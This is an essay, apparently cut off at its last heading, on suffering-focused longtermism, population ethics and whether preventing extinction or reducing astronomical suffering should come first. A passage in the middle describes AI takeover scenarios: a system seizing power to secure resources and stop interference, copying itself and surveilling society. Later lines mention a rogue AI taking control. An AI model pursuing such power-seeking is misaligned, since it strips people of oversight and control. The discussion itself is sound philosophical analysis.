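# Suffering-focused longtermism: how rejecting total utilitarianism changes long-term priorities

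## Longtermism, totalism and the views that reject it

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. In *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection by supporters and critics of the view, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) contrast it with ordinary appeals to plan ahead on climate change or poverty, which concern the next few decades or perhaps the next century. Longtermists consider the next thousands or even millions of years.

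The usual argument for longtermism is that an enormous number of happy people could live after us if humanity survives, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction looks like one of the best things anyone can do. This argument assumes that creating happy lives makes the world better. Many people deny this, though they agree that a happy life is good for the person who has it. If they are right, does the case for longtermism fail?

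Suffering-focused longtermists give little or no weight to creating happy lives, but they still put the far future first because of how much suffering it might contain. They would prioritize preventing futures with astronomical amounts of suffering over preventing extinction.

### The views and their names

Strong longtermism is the thesis that far-future effects mostly determine which option is best. A donor who accepts it would first rank charities by how much they help people living a century or more from now, and would expect the best charity overall to be at or near the top of that ranking.

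According to totalism, one population is better than another if its total welfare is higher, so adding happy lives makes the world better. On this view, ten billion happy people are better than five billion equally happy ones. *Population Ethics*, a survey article on the website utilitarianism.net, also covers rivals to totalism, including theories that rank populations by average welfare and theories that count an added life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some critical level.

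According to the most relevant rivals to totalism, adding a good life does not improve things at all. The Asymmetry is the view that we ought to avoid creating bad lives but are not required to create good ones. It implies that a couple ought not to conceive a child they know would live in constant agony, but may decline to conceive one they know would be happy. Many people find both conclusions obvious, but it is hard to build a theory that implies both. The philosopher Teruji Thomas has worked one out formally.

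Person-affecting views offer one explanation of the second verdict. They hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, and if the second couple stay childless, no child exists for whom this is worse. Versions of the view differ importantly in how they compare outcomes in which different people exist.

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritise reducing suffering, usually severe suffering, above all else. The simplest example, from Knutsson and Vinding's *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* (2024), is the view that our only moral duty is to reduce suffering as much as we can. Most suffering-focused views are milder. Some hold that happiness has value but ranks below the relief of suffering, and others combine a duty to minimise suffering with rights that protect life and autonomy. Accepting the Asymmetry does not by itself make someone suffering-focused,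 since they can still care a great deal about making existing people happier. But Knutsson and Vinding note that someone who thinks extra beings do not make things better will tend to focus on suffering if they also accept other ethical ideas that people generally find reasonable.

An s-risk, short for "suffering risk", is a risk of events that cause suffering on a cosmically significant scale, relative to the future suffering we can expect to influence. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) gives an example of an s-risk that is not an existential risk, in which an event creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" for outcomes that wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically cut its potential. In the example, nearly all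 of that potential survives, since only one being in ten billion is unhappy. An earlier definition of s-risks required only that the suffering vastly exceed all suffering on Earth so far, so a galactic civilisation with nothing worse than occasional headaches might have counted. The comparison with expected future suffering is stricter, and whether the Center's own example meets it depends on how much suffering one expects anyway.

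### Who the suffering-focused longtermists are

The Center on Long-Term Risk credits the essayist Brian Tomasik with essentially coining the term. Tomasik first posted a collection of essays on utilitarianism in 2006 and renamed it "Essays on Reducing Suffering" two years later, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. From 2011 he wrote about the suffering that space colonisation might bring. In July 2013 he ran a poll to name a new organisation for research on future suffering, which became the Foundational Research Institute. Lukas Gloor also wrote for the institute, which changed its name to the Center on Long-Term Risk in March 2020. By then it had moved to London. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) described its new strategy as building a research community around s-risks. Much of its work concerns conflict between advanced AI systems. Its *Summer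 Update 2025* (2025) also describes experiments on how language models come to adopt undesirable personas.

Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering in 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Reducing Suffering*. In its *Essay contest*, the center makes its case for longtermism without appealing to the value of happy lives. It holds that suffering matters equally whenever it occurs, so if most sentient beings, including animals and possibly artificial minds, will live in the long-term future, we should focus on long-term consequences and prioritise reducing s-risk.

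### The totalist case for preventing extinction

The best-known estimates on the other side come from Greaves and MacAskill (2021). *The case for strong longtermism* estimates the number of future people, counting any descendants of comparable moral status, including digital ones. A civilisation that stays on Earth and lasts a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, gives 10¹⁴ future lives. Settling the solar system gives 10²⁷. Settling the Milky Way gives 10³⁶, or 10⁴⁵ if digital minds are possible. These figures are so many orders of magnitude apart that the largest scenario given non-negligible credence dominates the expected number. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way alone adds 10³² expected lives.

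Greaves and MacAskill hold that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10²⁴. Readers who distrust estimates that rely on a small probability of humanity spreading through the galaxy can run the same calculations with 10¹⁸, or with 10¹⁴, which assumes no space settlement and no digital minds.

Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point lowers its probability by 10⁻⁸. With 10²⁴ expected lives, that is worth as much as saving 10⁻⁸ × 10²⁴ = 10¹⁶ lives, or ten quadrillion. With 10¹⁴ expected lives, it is still worth as much as saving a million.

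To compare ways of spending money, they use malaria bednets as a rough upper limit on the good a donor can do in the near future. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The table gives their estimates of how many lives, or the equivalent, $100 would save if spent elsewhere, for each assumed size of the future.

| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
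| NASA's past survey of large asteroids | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing extinction-level pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The inputs vary in quality. For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill use a 1 in 22,000 risk of extinction over the next hundred years, averaged from published estimates, and assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would lower that risk by 1% in relative terms. For AI, they admit that no hard quantitative evidence exists. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century, well below the 1–10% they report from expert surveys, and estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would lower that chance by 1% in relative terms. That is an absolute reduction of 0.001% per $1 billion, or 10⁻¹² per $100. Multiplying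 10⁻¹² by 10²⁴ gives the trillion in the table.

All of this assumes that future lives are on average well worth living, and that the absence of each one is a loss. Without the second assumption, the losses in the first three rows include only the deaths of people alive when the asteroid or the virus arrives. Greaves and MacAskill accept this. They write that, in the spirit of a person-affecting view, premature extinction is "in itself at worst neutral", because nobody is left for whom the absence of future people is worse.

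### A future with people in it either way

Their answer uses a concept they developed to address a different worry, that the effects of anything we do now will fade within a few generations. A persistent state is a condition of the world that, once entered, is expected to last for an extremely long time. Extinction is the clearest example. Suppose that two such states differ greatly in value, that the world is in neither yet but may soon enter one of them, and that we can change the probability of each. Then our influence lasts because the state persists.

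Another is rule by a superintelligent AI, one that far exceeds human ability in almost every domain. Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways this could happen. An AI system might take power for itself, to secure resources for its goals and stop anyone from interfering. Or an authoritarian leader might win a decisive lead in AI, use it to dominate the world and, before he dies, hand power to a system that shares his goals. In both cases the AI ruler would not age, could copy itself like other software, and could monitor all of society for signs of revolt. It would have reason to settle other star systems, since more resources help with almost any goal, and to keep a large workforce. These futures could therefore be as populous as those totalists hope for.

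They answer the objection from population ethics by arguing that, with AI, "there will be a large population in the future either way", and that the open question is how well those people live. Given two galactic civilisations of equal size, one made up of a dictator's terrified subjects and the other of free and healthy people, someone can prefer the second without believing that creating happy people is good. The same reply works for pessimists who expect the future to be bad on balance. These pessimists have no reason to prevent extinction for the future's sake, but they have a reason to make a civilisation that will exist anyway less bad.

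The two civilisations would not contain the same individuals, however, because any policy with large effects changes who meets whom and so who is born. On narrow person-affecting views, outcomes with different members cannot be compared, so the reply fails. Greaves and MacAskill find such views implausible for this reason, and it is hard to disagree, since a narrow view would also leave us unable to say that a ruined climate is worse for the people of the year 2300 than a stable one. Wide person-affecting views pair each member of the smaller population with some member of the larger and compare their welfare, and these views mostly agree with totalism about AI catastrophes. Southan (2022), summarising work by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, describes the change of argument as a move from the number of worthwhile lives to their average well-being. Suffering-focused views need no pairing,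 since the victims' identities make no difference if a life of agony is bad whoever lives it.

Denying the value of happy lives also gives less protection from longtermist demands than one might hope. *Neutrality about creating good lives* (Steele 2022) examines the principle that adding a good life does not make the world better. Under this principle, many additional good lives cannot outweigh an extreme deterioration in the lives of people now alive, but they can still keep the outcome from counting as worse. The philosopher John Broome called this "greedy neutrality". Steele concludes that anyone who wants to resist longtermist calls to action should challenge the empirical assumptions behind them.

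Greaves and MacAskill's argument now appears in *Essays on Longtermism*, and its central thesis has kept its wording. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, a chapter by Greaves and Tarsney in the same book, quotes the thesis from a 2023 version that matches the 2021 wording. Greaves and Tarsney think the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and they leave open whether a more expansive form is true. Greaves and MacAskill had already conceded something similar in a footnote to the 2021 paper. They were unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if a tenth of world output already went to the best long-term projects.

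### What the AI estimate counts

The reply shows that a non-totalist can care about the far future, but not that she can use the figure of a trillion lives per $100. That figure is based on the assumptions that every AI catastrophe would be "as bad as or worse than human extinction" and that extinction would mean the loss of 10²⁴ lives, nearly all of them lives that would never begin. Someone who sees no loss in lives that never begin has to recalculate the figure.

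If an AI system kills everyone and its successors feel nothing, there is no large population either way. For her, the harm is the death of about eight billion people, and 10⁻¹² × 8 billion comes to 0.008 lives per $100, a third of what bednets achieve. The 1–10% risk from the expert surveys raises the result to between 0.08 and 0.8 lives, well above the bednet figure, but the beneficiaries are people alive this century, so the result does not support longtermism.

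Greaves and MacAskill say that an AI workforce might well have moral status. Suppose it does and its members suffer. If preventing one miserable life is worth as much as saving one ordinary life (many suffering-focused people would value it far more), AI spending does as much good as the same spending on bednets once the average catastrophe contains 25 billion more miserable lives than the future it replaces. That is one in 40 trillion of the 10²⁴ expected lives, a fraction so small that the far future could dominate the calculation even for someone who gives happy lives no weight.

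The assumption that $1 billion averts one catastrophe in a hundred was made for AI catastrophes in general, however, and spending that prevents a takeover by unfeeling machines may do little to prevent the rarer catastrophes that involve mass suffering. Bednets may also be the wrong benchmark for a donor who cares above all about suffering. Work against factory farming, which Greaves and MacAskill leave out to avoid comparing welfare between species, may be a stronger alternative.

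The phrase "more than the future it displaces" is even more awkward. Totalists can usually assume that a future under human control is the better one. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) describes the prevailing approach as avoiding "roughly zero-value futures", a label it applies to both human extinction and AI takeover. For someone who counts suffering, extinction may well have a value near zero, while a takeover could be far worse. So could a future that humans control, if it spreads something like factory farming across many planets. If the human future would contain more suffering than the AI's, the figure for AI safety changes sign. Greaves and MacAskill's calculation does not estimate either amount of suffering.

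## From preventing suffering to preventing the worst futures

Nobody knows how much suffering a future run by humans, or by an AI system, would contain. Suffering-focused longtermists think we can set priorities anyway, because a few kinds of very bad future could contain vastly more suffering than the rest. Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, breaks the case into three premises, which come to roughly this:

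1. Longtermism: most of the suffering we can influence lies in the long-term future.
2. Suffering focus: preventing severe suffering matters more than creating happiness.
3. Worst-case focus: most expected suffering lies in the worst futures, so the best way to reduce it is to make those futures less likely. (To get expected suffering, multiply the suffering in each possible future by its probability and add up the results.)

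Baumann accepts a moderate version of each premise and rejects the strong versions.

Baumann raises a difficulty for the first premise, which requires that we can affect what happens to future beings. If a million times as many people live in the future, a million times as much may be at stake, but a million times as many people will also influence the outcome, so the two factors might cancel out. He answers that we can influence later generations but they cannot influence us, and everyone in an interstellar civilisation would come after the comparatively few people alive now. This gives us more than an equal share of influence, though it is hard to say how much more. According to Rozas's *Review of the book*, Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) also assumes that what we do now could make s-risks more or less likely.

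### Why suffering might come first

*Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Vinding, 2020) defends the second premise at book length. Vinding uses "suffering" to mean a state that feels bad overall, so the ache in a runner's legs does not count if she is enjoying the race.

Many people would refuse to spend any time in the worst possible agony in exchange for ten years of the greatest possible bliss. Vinding guesses that even the most willing would accept about a day of agony, a ratio of 3,650 days of bliss to one of agony, and that hardly anybody would accept ten years. He concludes that the worst suffering is far worse than the greatest happiness is good.

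The apparent asymmetry between extreme pain and extreme pleasure may reflect human biology more than value. Lukas Gloor points out that evolution probably selected more strongly against animals giving themselves endless pleasure than against animals torturing themselves, so it may have limited pleasure more than pain. Engineered minds need not have that limit, and they could make up much of the future population. Gloor also takes seriously the opposing view that suffering has an urgency no bliss can match, even bliss that has been engineered.

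Trade-offs between people look worse than trade-offs within a life. Torturing one person to give a crowd great pleasure seems wrong, however large the crowd. We may still recoil from torturing one person to save a crowd from even worse torture, but Vinding finds it far more plausible that this could be right. He also appeals to the philosopher Derek Parfit's compensation principle, under which benefits to people who are already well off cannot compensate for burdens on somebody else. Applied strictly, the principle rules out a great deal. It would forbid driving to the beach for pleasure, because the drive exposes strangers to a small risk of agonising injury, yet few of us think we ought to stay at home.

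Vinding's view is stronger than the second premise needs. He holds that some suffering is so bad that the sufferer cannot consent to it and judges, while it lasts, that no good could make up for it. In his view, nothing can outweigh such suffering. One of his examples is the pilot Dax Cowart. In 1973 a gas explosion severely burned two thirds of Cowart's skin, and doctors treated him against his will for 14 months. He later earned a law degree, married and called himself happy, but still wished he had died instead. Vinding is unwilling to tell people like Cowart that they are mistaken.

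But someone in ecstasy might judge with equal conviction that her joy was worth any amount of agony. Vinding doubts that such ecstasy exists, and says that if the two judgments conflict, we should side with whoever is worst off. Readers who don't already prioritize the worst off will want a further reason to side with them.

His argument from diminishing returns is milder and matters more for longtermism. On this view, each extra happy life adds less value as the number of happy lives grows, while each extra miserable life is as bad as the last. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of happy lives grows with the square root of their number. Then 10,000 happy lives balance 100 miserable ones. If the whole population becomes a million times larger, the happy lives add 100,000 units of value while the miserable ones subtract 100 million. Someone who cares about both happiness and suffering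 in a small population would therefore care almost exclusively about suffering in a population that fills a galaxy.

The example also shows what is wrong with the view. It implies that a mixture of lives that is neutral in one village becomes a disaster when a million identical villages exist, although nobody in any of them is worse off. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit insisted that the badness of extra suffering never declines. He was tempted to think that the value of extra happiness does decline, but he rejected the idea because of its implications.

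### How much more suffering has to count

Gloor calls a view downside-focused if, given the facts, it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely. Upside-focused views mainly recommend bringing about very good outcomes. Two people with the same ethics can differ on which to prioritize if one is more optimistic about the future.

He estimates that a view becomes downside-focused once it treats reducing extreme suffering as perhaps 100 or 1,000 times more important than creating the best possible happiness. At lower ratios, whether the view is downside-focused depends on details. He adds that there is no uniquely correct way to measure happiness against suffering, so a ratio means little unless we specify exactly what it compares.

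In one of his cases, a vast population has 99 people who live very well for every one who suffers greatly. Someone who counts each miserable life ten times as heavily as a happy one will still think this future wonderful. At 100 times, they will think it slightly worse than an empty universe, and at 1,000 times, a catastrophe.

### What follows from the Asymmetry alone

Many people would hesitate to accept a ratio of 100 to one. Baumann suggests they may not need to, since accepting both the Asymmetry and longtermism could be enough to imply a focus on s-risks. Checking this requires a theory that compares whole populations. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas, 2019) provides one.

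He calls it a "wide, hard" view. "Wide" means that we should generally improve future lives even if doing so changes who lives them. "Hard" means that we should not create extra people, however happy, at a cost to those who will exist anyway. To compare two outcomes, we add up three terms:

- the difference in total welfare for the necessary people, who exist in both outcomes;
- the difference in total welfare for the contingent people, who exist in only one outcome, counting only as many from the larger group as the smaller group can match;
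- the total welfare of the excess people in the larger group, but only if their lives are bad.

Adam represents the present generation. In outcome A he has a welfare of 9, and four new people have 5 each. In outcome B he has 10, and two different new people have 3 each. The new people within each outcome have equal welfare, so it doesn't matter which of them we treat as the excess.

| Term | A compared with B |
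|---|---|
| Adam | 9 − 10 = −1 |
| Two matched people | 10 − 6 = +4 |
| Two excess people with good lives | 0 |
| Total | +3 |

We ought to choose A. A totalist agrees, but by a margin of 13, because she also counts the 10 units the excess pair enjoy. If B contained no new people, there would be nobody to match, so only Adam's loss would count and we ought to choose B. If the new people in A had miserable lives at −5 each, the three terms would be −1, −16 and −10.

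Raising a matched person's welfare from 3 to 5 counts exactly as much as raising it from −5 to −3. So if a large population will exist whatever we do, as Greaves and MacAskill expect, turning a mediocre future into a superb one can matter as much as preventing a terrible one. The Asymmetry shifts priority from how many people there will be to how well they live, but it does not give priority to preventing suffering.

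Thomas's theory also permits us to create some mixtures of good and bad lives, provided that existing people are no worse off. It assesses risky choices by the expected number of people and their expected total welfare. Suppose we must choose between an empty future and a gamble with a 99% chance of a wonderful civilisation and a 1% chance of an equally large hellish one. If the hellish lives are less than 99 times as bad as the wonderful ones are good, expected welfare is positive and the theory seems to permit the gamble. Lowering the 1% chance would still be an improvement, but no more valuable than raising expected welfare by the same amount by making good lives better.

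Anyone who wants to single out s-risks therefore has to add something to the Asymmetry. They could give suffering extra weight, or argue on factual grounds that we can prevent more misery than we can create happiness among people who will exist anyway.

A more general problem is that the theory's verdicts can form a cycle. Take three options: Adam alone with welfare 10, Adam at 11 with Eve at 1, and Adam at 9 with Eve at 8. On this theory, we ought to prefer the second option to the first, because Adam gains. We ought to prefer the third to the second, because both people exist either way and their total welfare is 17 rather than 12. But we ought to prefer the first to the third, because Adam loses in the third and Eve's good life counts for nothing. Thomas suggests borrowing methods from voting theory, where majority preferences among candidates can also form a cycle.

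### Narrow views and bad lives

Narrow person-affecting views threaten longtermism more than this one does. Suppose a small sacrifice by the present generation would give the people of the 24th century excellent lives. Without it, different people would live then, with lives only just worth living. On a narrow view, the present generation ought to refuse. Thomas explains that present people can complain if they make the sacrifice, but nobody can complain if they don't, because the people who then exist have lives worth living and could not have had better ones. Much of what longtermists hope to do for future people would also change who is born, so it counts for little on such a view.

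If the people who would live without the sacrifice would be miserable, they do have a complaint, and it could easily outweigh the one about the sacrifice. Replacing bad lives with good ones therefore still matters on many narrow views, though not on those that treat any populations with different members as incomparable. Thomas expects a great many views to support work that reduces the number and severity of bad future lives. A narrow view gives less reason to be a longtermist than a wide one does, but a longtermist who holds a narrow view will have priorities closer to Vinding's.

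### Do happy lives count for nothing?

MacAskill thinks the Asymmetry is a mistake. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues that any argument that creating a life of suffering is bad would also be a good argument that creating a flourishing life is good. He also imagines some happy children going on to live rewarding lives, and thinks that, intuitively, the world is at least a little better because they exist.

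Vinding replies that plenty of arguments support only one side. One is that misery is a problem for the person who suffers it, while the absence of pleasure is not a problem for anyone if nobody exists to miss it. He adds that the example of the children does not separate the value of continuing a life from the value of starting one. Supporters of the Asymmetry can agree that it is good for existing children to grow up happy.

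Vinding is right that MacAskill's claim about "any argument" is too sweeping. But some readers will imagine a child not yet conceived and still think the world would be a little better with her in it, and Vinding's reply gives them no reason to change their minds. He also complains that the chapter never asks whether happy lives can outweigh miserable ones. This seems more important to me, because it applies even if MacAskill is right. Someone can agree that each happy child makes the world better and still think that no number of them would make up for one child in torment.

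Surveys give some idea of how common these views are. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola and colleagues asked American participants to compare civilisations that would last millions of years and differ only in size: 1,000 people or 10,000, one million or ten million, one billion or ten billion. When everyone was unhappy, participants preferred the smaller civilisation, and more strongly as the numbers grew. When everyone was happy, they preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but the preference for more people weakened as the numbers grew, and they preferred one billion to ten billion. The median ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million.

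In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, Vinding infers from these results that people on average care more about preventing a vast miserable population than about creating a vast happy one, and that democratic institutions would share this priority if they represented their voters. He expects the gap to persist, and perhaps widen, at astronomical scales, which the survey did not test. However, preferring one billion happy people to ten billion goes beyond neutrality, since it treats the extra people as a drawback. Participants may have been thinking of overcrowding, although the researchers told them it would not be a problem.

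Other answers were less favourable to a strong suffering focus. On average, participants wanted at least three happy people for each unhappy one before they thought a population better than none. In a pilot study, the researchers asked 172 people about pushing a button to create a new world, and the median ratio was 100 to one. A change of wording was enough to move answers from well below Gloor's threshold to roughly the bottom of it. Participants also thought it would be acceptable for 18% of people to experience the worst suffering imaginable if the other 82% were very mildly happy. I would not put much weight on these numbers as evidence for or against a strong suffering focus.

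### Where most of the suffering lies

Gloor illustrates the third premise with two kinds of future. In 10% of futures, things continue as they are today, with factory farms, disease and wild animals that die young, all confined to Earth. In another 10%, intelligence from Earth spreads through space and creates astronomical suffering, with little or no happiness. Suppose each future of the first kind contains one unit of suffering and each of the second kind contains a million.

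Turning every ordinary future into a paradise would remove 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 units of expected suffering. Cutting the probability of astronomical suffering from 10% to 9% would remove about 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 units, a hundred thousand times as much. A cut of 0.00001 percentage points would remove about 0.1 units, as much as turning every ordinary future into a paradise.

The figure of a million is an assumption, but Vinding estimates that more than ten million times as much suffering could exist beyond Earth as could ever exist on it. The result also depends very little on the 10% probability. If only one future in a million were astronomically bad, those futures would, by his estimate, still contain ten times as much expected suffering as the ordinary ones. At probabilities that low, the argument begins to resemble Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward overrides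 everything else, and Baumann warns against reasoning this way. He also notes that s-risks may be much harder to reduce than suffering on a smaller scale.

A bigger weakness is that the example leaves out intermediate futures. If half of all futures were large and mostly happy but contained 250,000 units of suffering each, they would contribute 125,000 units of expected suffering, more than the 100,000 from the worst futures. Improving these mostly happy futures would then be at least as important as preventing the worst ones. Baumann thinks it is unclear how much future suffering would occur in the worst cases, and so favours a moderate rather than exclusive focus on them.

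The severity of wars and disasters may follow a power law, in which a few enormous events cause most of the deaths. Gloor tentatively suggests that future suffering may follow the same pattern, with extreme outcomes accounting for most of it. He also estimates that a near-paradise is about 40 times less likely than the broad range of outcomes in which space colonisation produces much less happiness. His own hunch is closer to 100 times, but he lowered the figure because other people are more hopeful.

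In his book, Vinding argues that an s-risk requires only large-scale space colonisation and too little concern for suffering among those who carry it out. He finds neither far-fetched, since humans already kill more than 60 billion land animals a year, most of them from factory farms. Disaster could also come about in many unrelated ways. If there were twenty independent routes to disaster, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 18%, though nobody can reliably estimate the 1%.

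For the same reason, he doubts that the main goal should be to abolish suffering on Earth through biotechnology, a project associated with the philosopher David Pearce. Preventing a small part of the suffering that could exist beyond Earth might do more good. He recommends research on s-risks, efforts to spread concern for suffering, and cooperation with people who hold other values, since almost everyone wants to avoid the very worst futures. He also warns against dogmatic opposition to space colonisation, because if it persuades only compassionate people to stay on Earth, less compassionate people will settle space.

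## Why preventing extinction loses its priority

If humanity dies out before it settles other planets, it cannot spread suffering to them. People who think happy lives would make up for that suffering have strong reason to want humanity to survive and spread, but those who give happy lives little or no weight have to ask whether survival would do more harm than good.

Extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed. But Mogensen (2023) observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference is that others will outlive them. Totalists care about this because of the happy lives to come. Some philosophers want to preserve humanity because they value it for what it already is, and a suffering-focused view can leave room for that. But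 neither the harm to those killed nor the value of humanity as it already is depends on 10²⁴ future lives, so these reasons don't support the enormous figures behind the usual case for putting extinction first.

### Would settling space increase suffering?

Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, estimates a roughly 70% chance that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents. This estimate excludes happiness, so a galaxy with a trillion more joyful people and a thousand more miserable ones would count towards the 70%. In a footnote, he grants that colonisation would plausibly increase happiness too, and that some people think this makes up for the suffering.

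His main reason is that life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that captured much more could run vastly more minds, and unless suffering were exceedingly rare among them, more minds would mean more suffering. Settlers might also take wild animals to new planets, and scientists might simulate evolution in enough detail to create animals that die in pain soon after birth.

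Space colonists could relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere, on what David Pearce calls "cosmic rescue missions". Tomasik doubts they would do much of this, because we have found no alien life, any we do find may be bacteria, and environmentalists might want to leave it alone. But he also thinks there is perhaps a 10% chance that, on reflection, he would come to see suffering in ordinary physical processes throughout the universe. In that case, an advanced civilisation might be able to prevent a lot of it.

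Whether colonisation increases *expected* suffering depends on the amounts of suffering involved as well as their probabilities. Even if colonisation had a 70% chance of increasing suffering, it would reduce expected suffering if it prevented three times as much in the good cases as it caused in the bad ones.

### If aliens would come instead

Aliens might settle our part of the universe if we don't. Tomasik thinks humans may be more compassionate than the average civilisation, so he supposes that colonisation guided by humane values would cause 0.5 units of suffering and colonisation by aliens would cause 1 unit. If human colonisation were certain to stay guided by humane values, it would reduce expected suffering whenever the probability of aliens otherwise coming was above 50%.

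Ruthless competitors or a rogue AI might take control from those with humane values, though. He gives this a 50% chance and assumes the result would be as bad as colonisation by aliens.

- If humanity colonises space, expected suffering is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 units.
- If it does not, expected suffering is P × 1, where P is the probability that aliens come instead.

Colonising is therefore better only if P is above 75%. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident about aliens nobody has seen.

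All the inputs are guesses. He chose the two amounts of suffering for the sake of argument, and he suspects that a 50% chance of losing control is too low. If that chance is 90%, the threshold for P rises to 95%. If humane colonisers caused only 0.1 units of suffering and had a 10% chance of losing control, the threshold would fall to 19%. Human colonisation could even be worse than alien colonisation, because humans would tend to simulate minds like their own, which are more likely to be able to suffer.

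Anthony DiGiovanni, another suffering-focused writer, adds that aliens might arrive billions of years later than we would and so reach less of the universe. He also notes that P would be low if planets like Earth are rare, but that some models of how civilisations expand give high estimates. The calculation helps identify which questions matter, but it is very weak evidence about whether humanity should survive.

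### Catastrophes that civilisation survives

A pandemic or nuclear war could kill most people without ending humanity. Lukas Gloor estimates a probability of roughly 80–93% that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe would merely delay space colonisation, since the survivors would probably rebuild. (AI is different, because a system that replaced humanity might colonise space itself.)

Preventing such a catastrophe therefore has two effects. In 7–20% of cases, it allows colonisation that would otherwise never happen. In the rest, our present civilisation, rather than a rebuilt one, settles space. This could reduce suffering, because a collapse might leave the rebuilt civilisation with harsher values or more dangerous politics. Gloor thinks a rebuilt civilisation would more likely than not be worse, but he isn't confident. Overall, he tentatively judges that the first effect is larger,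 so preventing these catastrophes would slightly increase expected suffering.

That judgment is fragile because it depends on forecasting the suffering of a galactic civilisation more precisely than anyone can. Suppose colonisation by our civilisation is certain and would cause 100 units of suffering. If a catastrophe left an 80% chance of colonisation, a rebuilt civilisation would have to cause more than 125 units for prevention to reduce expected suffering. If it left a 93% chance, about 108 units would be enough. Prevention would therefore be good at either probability if the rebuilt civilisation caused over 25% more suffering than ours, but bad at both if it caused less than about 8% more.

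Gloor's milder conclusion, that this work is an unpromising way to reduce suffering, is easier to accept. The work's good and bad effects may nearly cancel out, and other work has a clearer benefit. He is more worried about efforts that only help survivors rebuild, since they would make colonisation more likely in the circumstances where he expects it to go worse. But he is unsure even about these, because some of them, such as emergency food supplies, might simply let people rebuild from a less desperate starting point.

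### The dispute over expected value

Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz have made the most detailed case that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value, even for many people who worry about suffering. But when they extrapolate today's world into space, whether the future is good depends on how much animals count. It is good on balance if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but bad if each counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives small animals much more weight.

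Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more trust in an argument about motives. Future people will probably want some of the things we would want after careful reflection, and many things we are indifferent to, but few will want what we think is terrible. With powerful technology, they will therefore likely put far more resources into creating good lives than bad ones. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that survivors might relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe, and that work to prevent extinction also promotes peace and prevents smaller catastrophes. They roughly estimate that preventing those smaller catastrophes has half as much long-term value as preventing extinction.

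DiGiovanni replies that most harm may be a by-product of other goals. Factory farming, for example, has grown enormously although few people want animals to suffer. Groups keen to expand will tend to outgrow others, and they will spread suffering along with life.

He also rejects the totalist assumption behind much of their case, because it leads to the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Totalism implies that, however large and happy a world without suffering is, some other world is better despite containing an even larger population in constant torment, as long as it also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. DiGiovanni finds this unacceptable. Giving suffering extra weight does not avoid it, since enough barely good lives would still outweigh the torment, so he favours views like Vinding's, on which no happiness can outweigh the worst suffering.

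Another of his arguments should worry totalists too. Many of them think a really good future requires many things, such as freedom, friendship and knowledge as well as pleasure. Pain alone is enough to make a future terrible. If so, futures that go partly wrong may contain a lot that is bad and little that is very good.

The disagreement about cosmic rescue missions is over one number, and neither side bases its figure on data. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future agents will spend 40 times as much on goals we would share as on goals directly opposed to ours, and they conclude that survival would relieve more suffering than it caused. DiGiovanni accepts the rest of their estimate but thinks the ratio should be 10 at most, which reverses the conclusion.

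Brauner and Grosse-Holz disagree less with DiGiovanni about what a suffering-focused donor should do. They concede that work aimed specifically at preventing extinction looks neutral or unexciting on the most sceptical suffering-focused view they consider. DiGiovanni claims only that the value of this work is not robustly positive, not that the work is harmful. He adds that anyone who values it mainly because it promotes cooperation would usually do better to promote cooperation directly.

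### Leaving the decision to our descendants

Our deep uncertainty may be a reason to prevent extinction. Our descendants will know more than we do, and if they conclude that settling space would be wrong, they can choose not to, whereas extinction cannot be undone. Some supporters of this argument, called the argument from option value, think it makes preventing extinction a top priority even for someone who gives only a 1–20% chance to the views that favour a large, happy future.

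Gloor thinks this argument gives option value far too much weight. Careful and compassionate people might well decide against colonisation if they found it would be terrible, but if such people are in charge, the future will probably contain little suffering anyway. In the worst futures, such people have lost control, so nobody will use the option to decide against colonisation.

Suppose that careful people rule in half of all futures and indifferent people rule in the other half. Colonising space would cause 2 units of suffering under the careful rulers and 100 under the indifferent ones, so expected suffering is 51 units. If the careful rulers always chose not to colonise, expected suffering would fall only to 50.

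Brauner and Grosse-Holz largely agree. In their model, the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, and option value adds just 0.07. Gloor still thinks the argument has some force, because even careful people might have some suffering left to prevent and might discover considerations that change their overall assessment. He expects the argument to matter a good deal to someone who finds totalism fairly plausible, but much less to someone who gives totalism only a small chance.

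### When both sides have astronomical stakes

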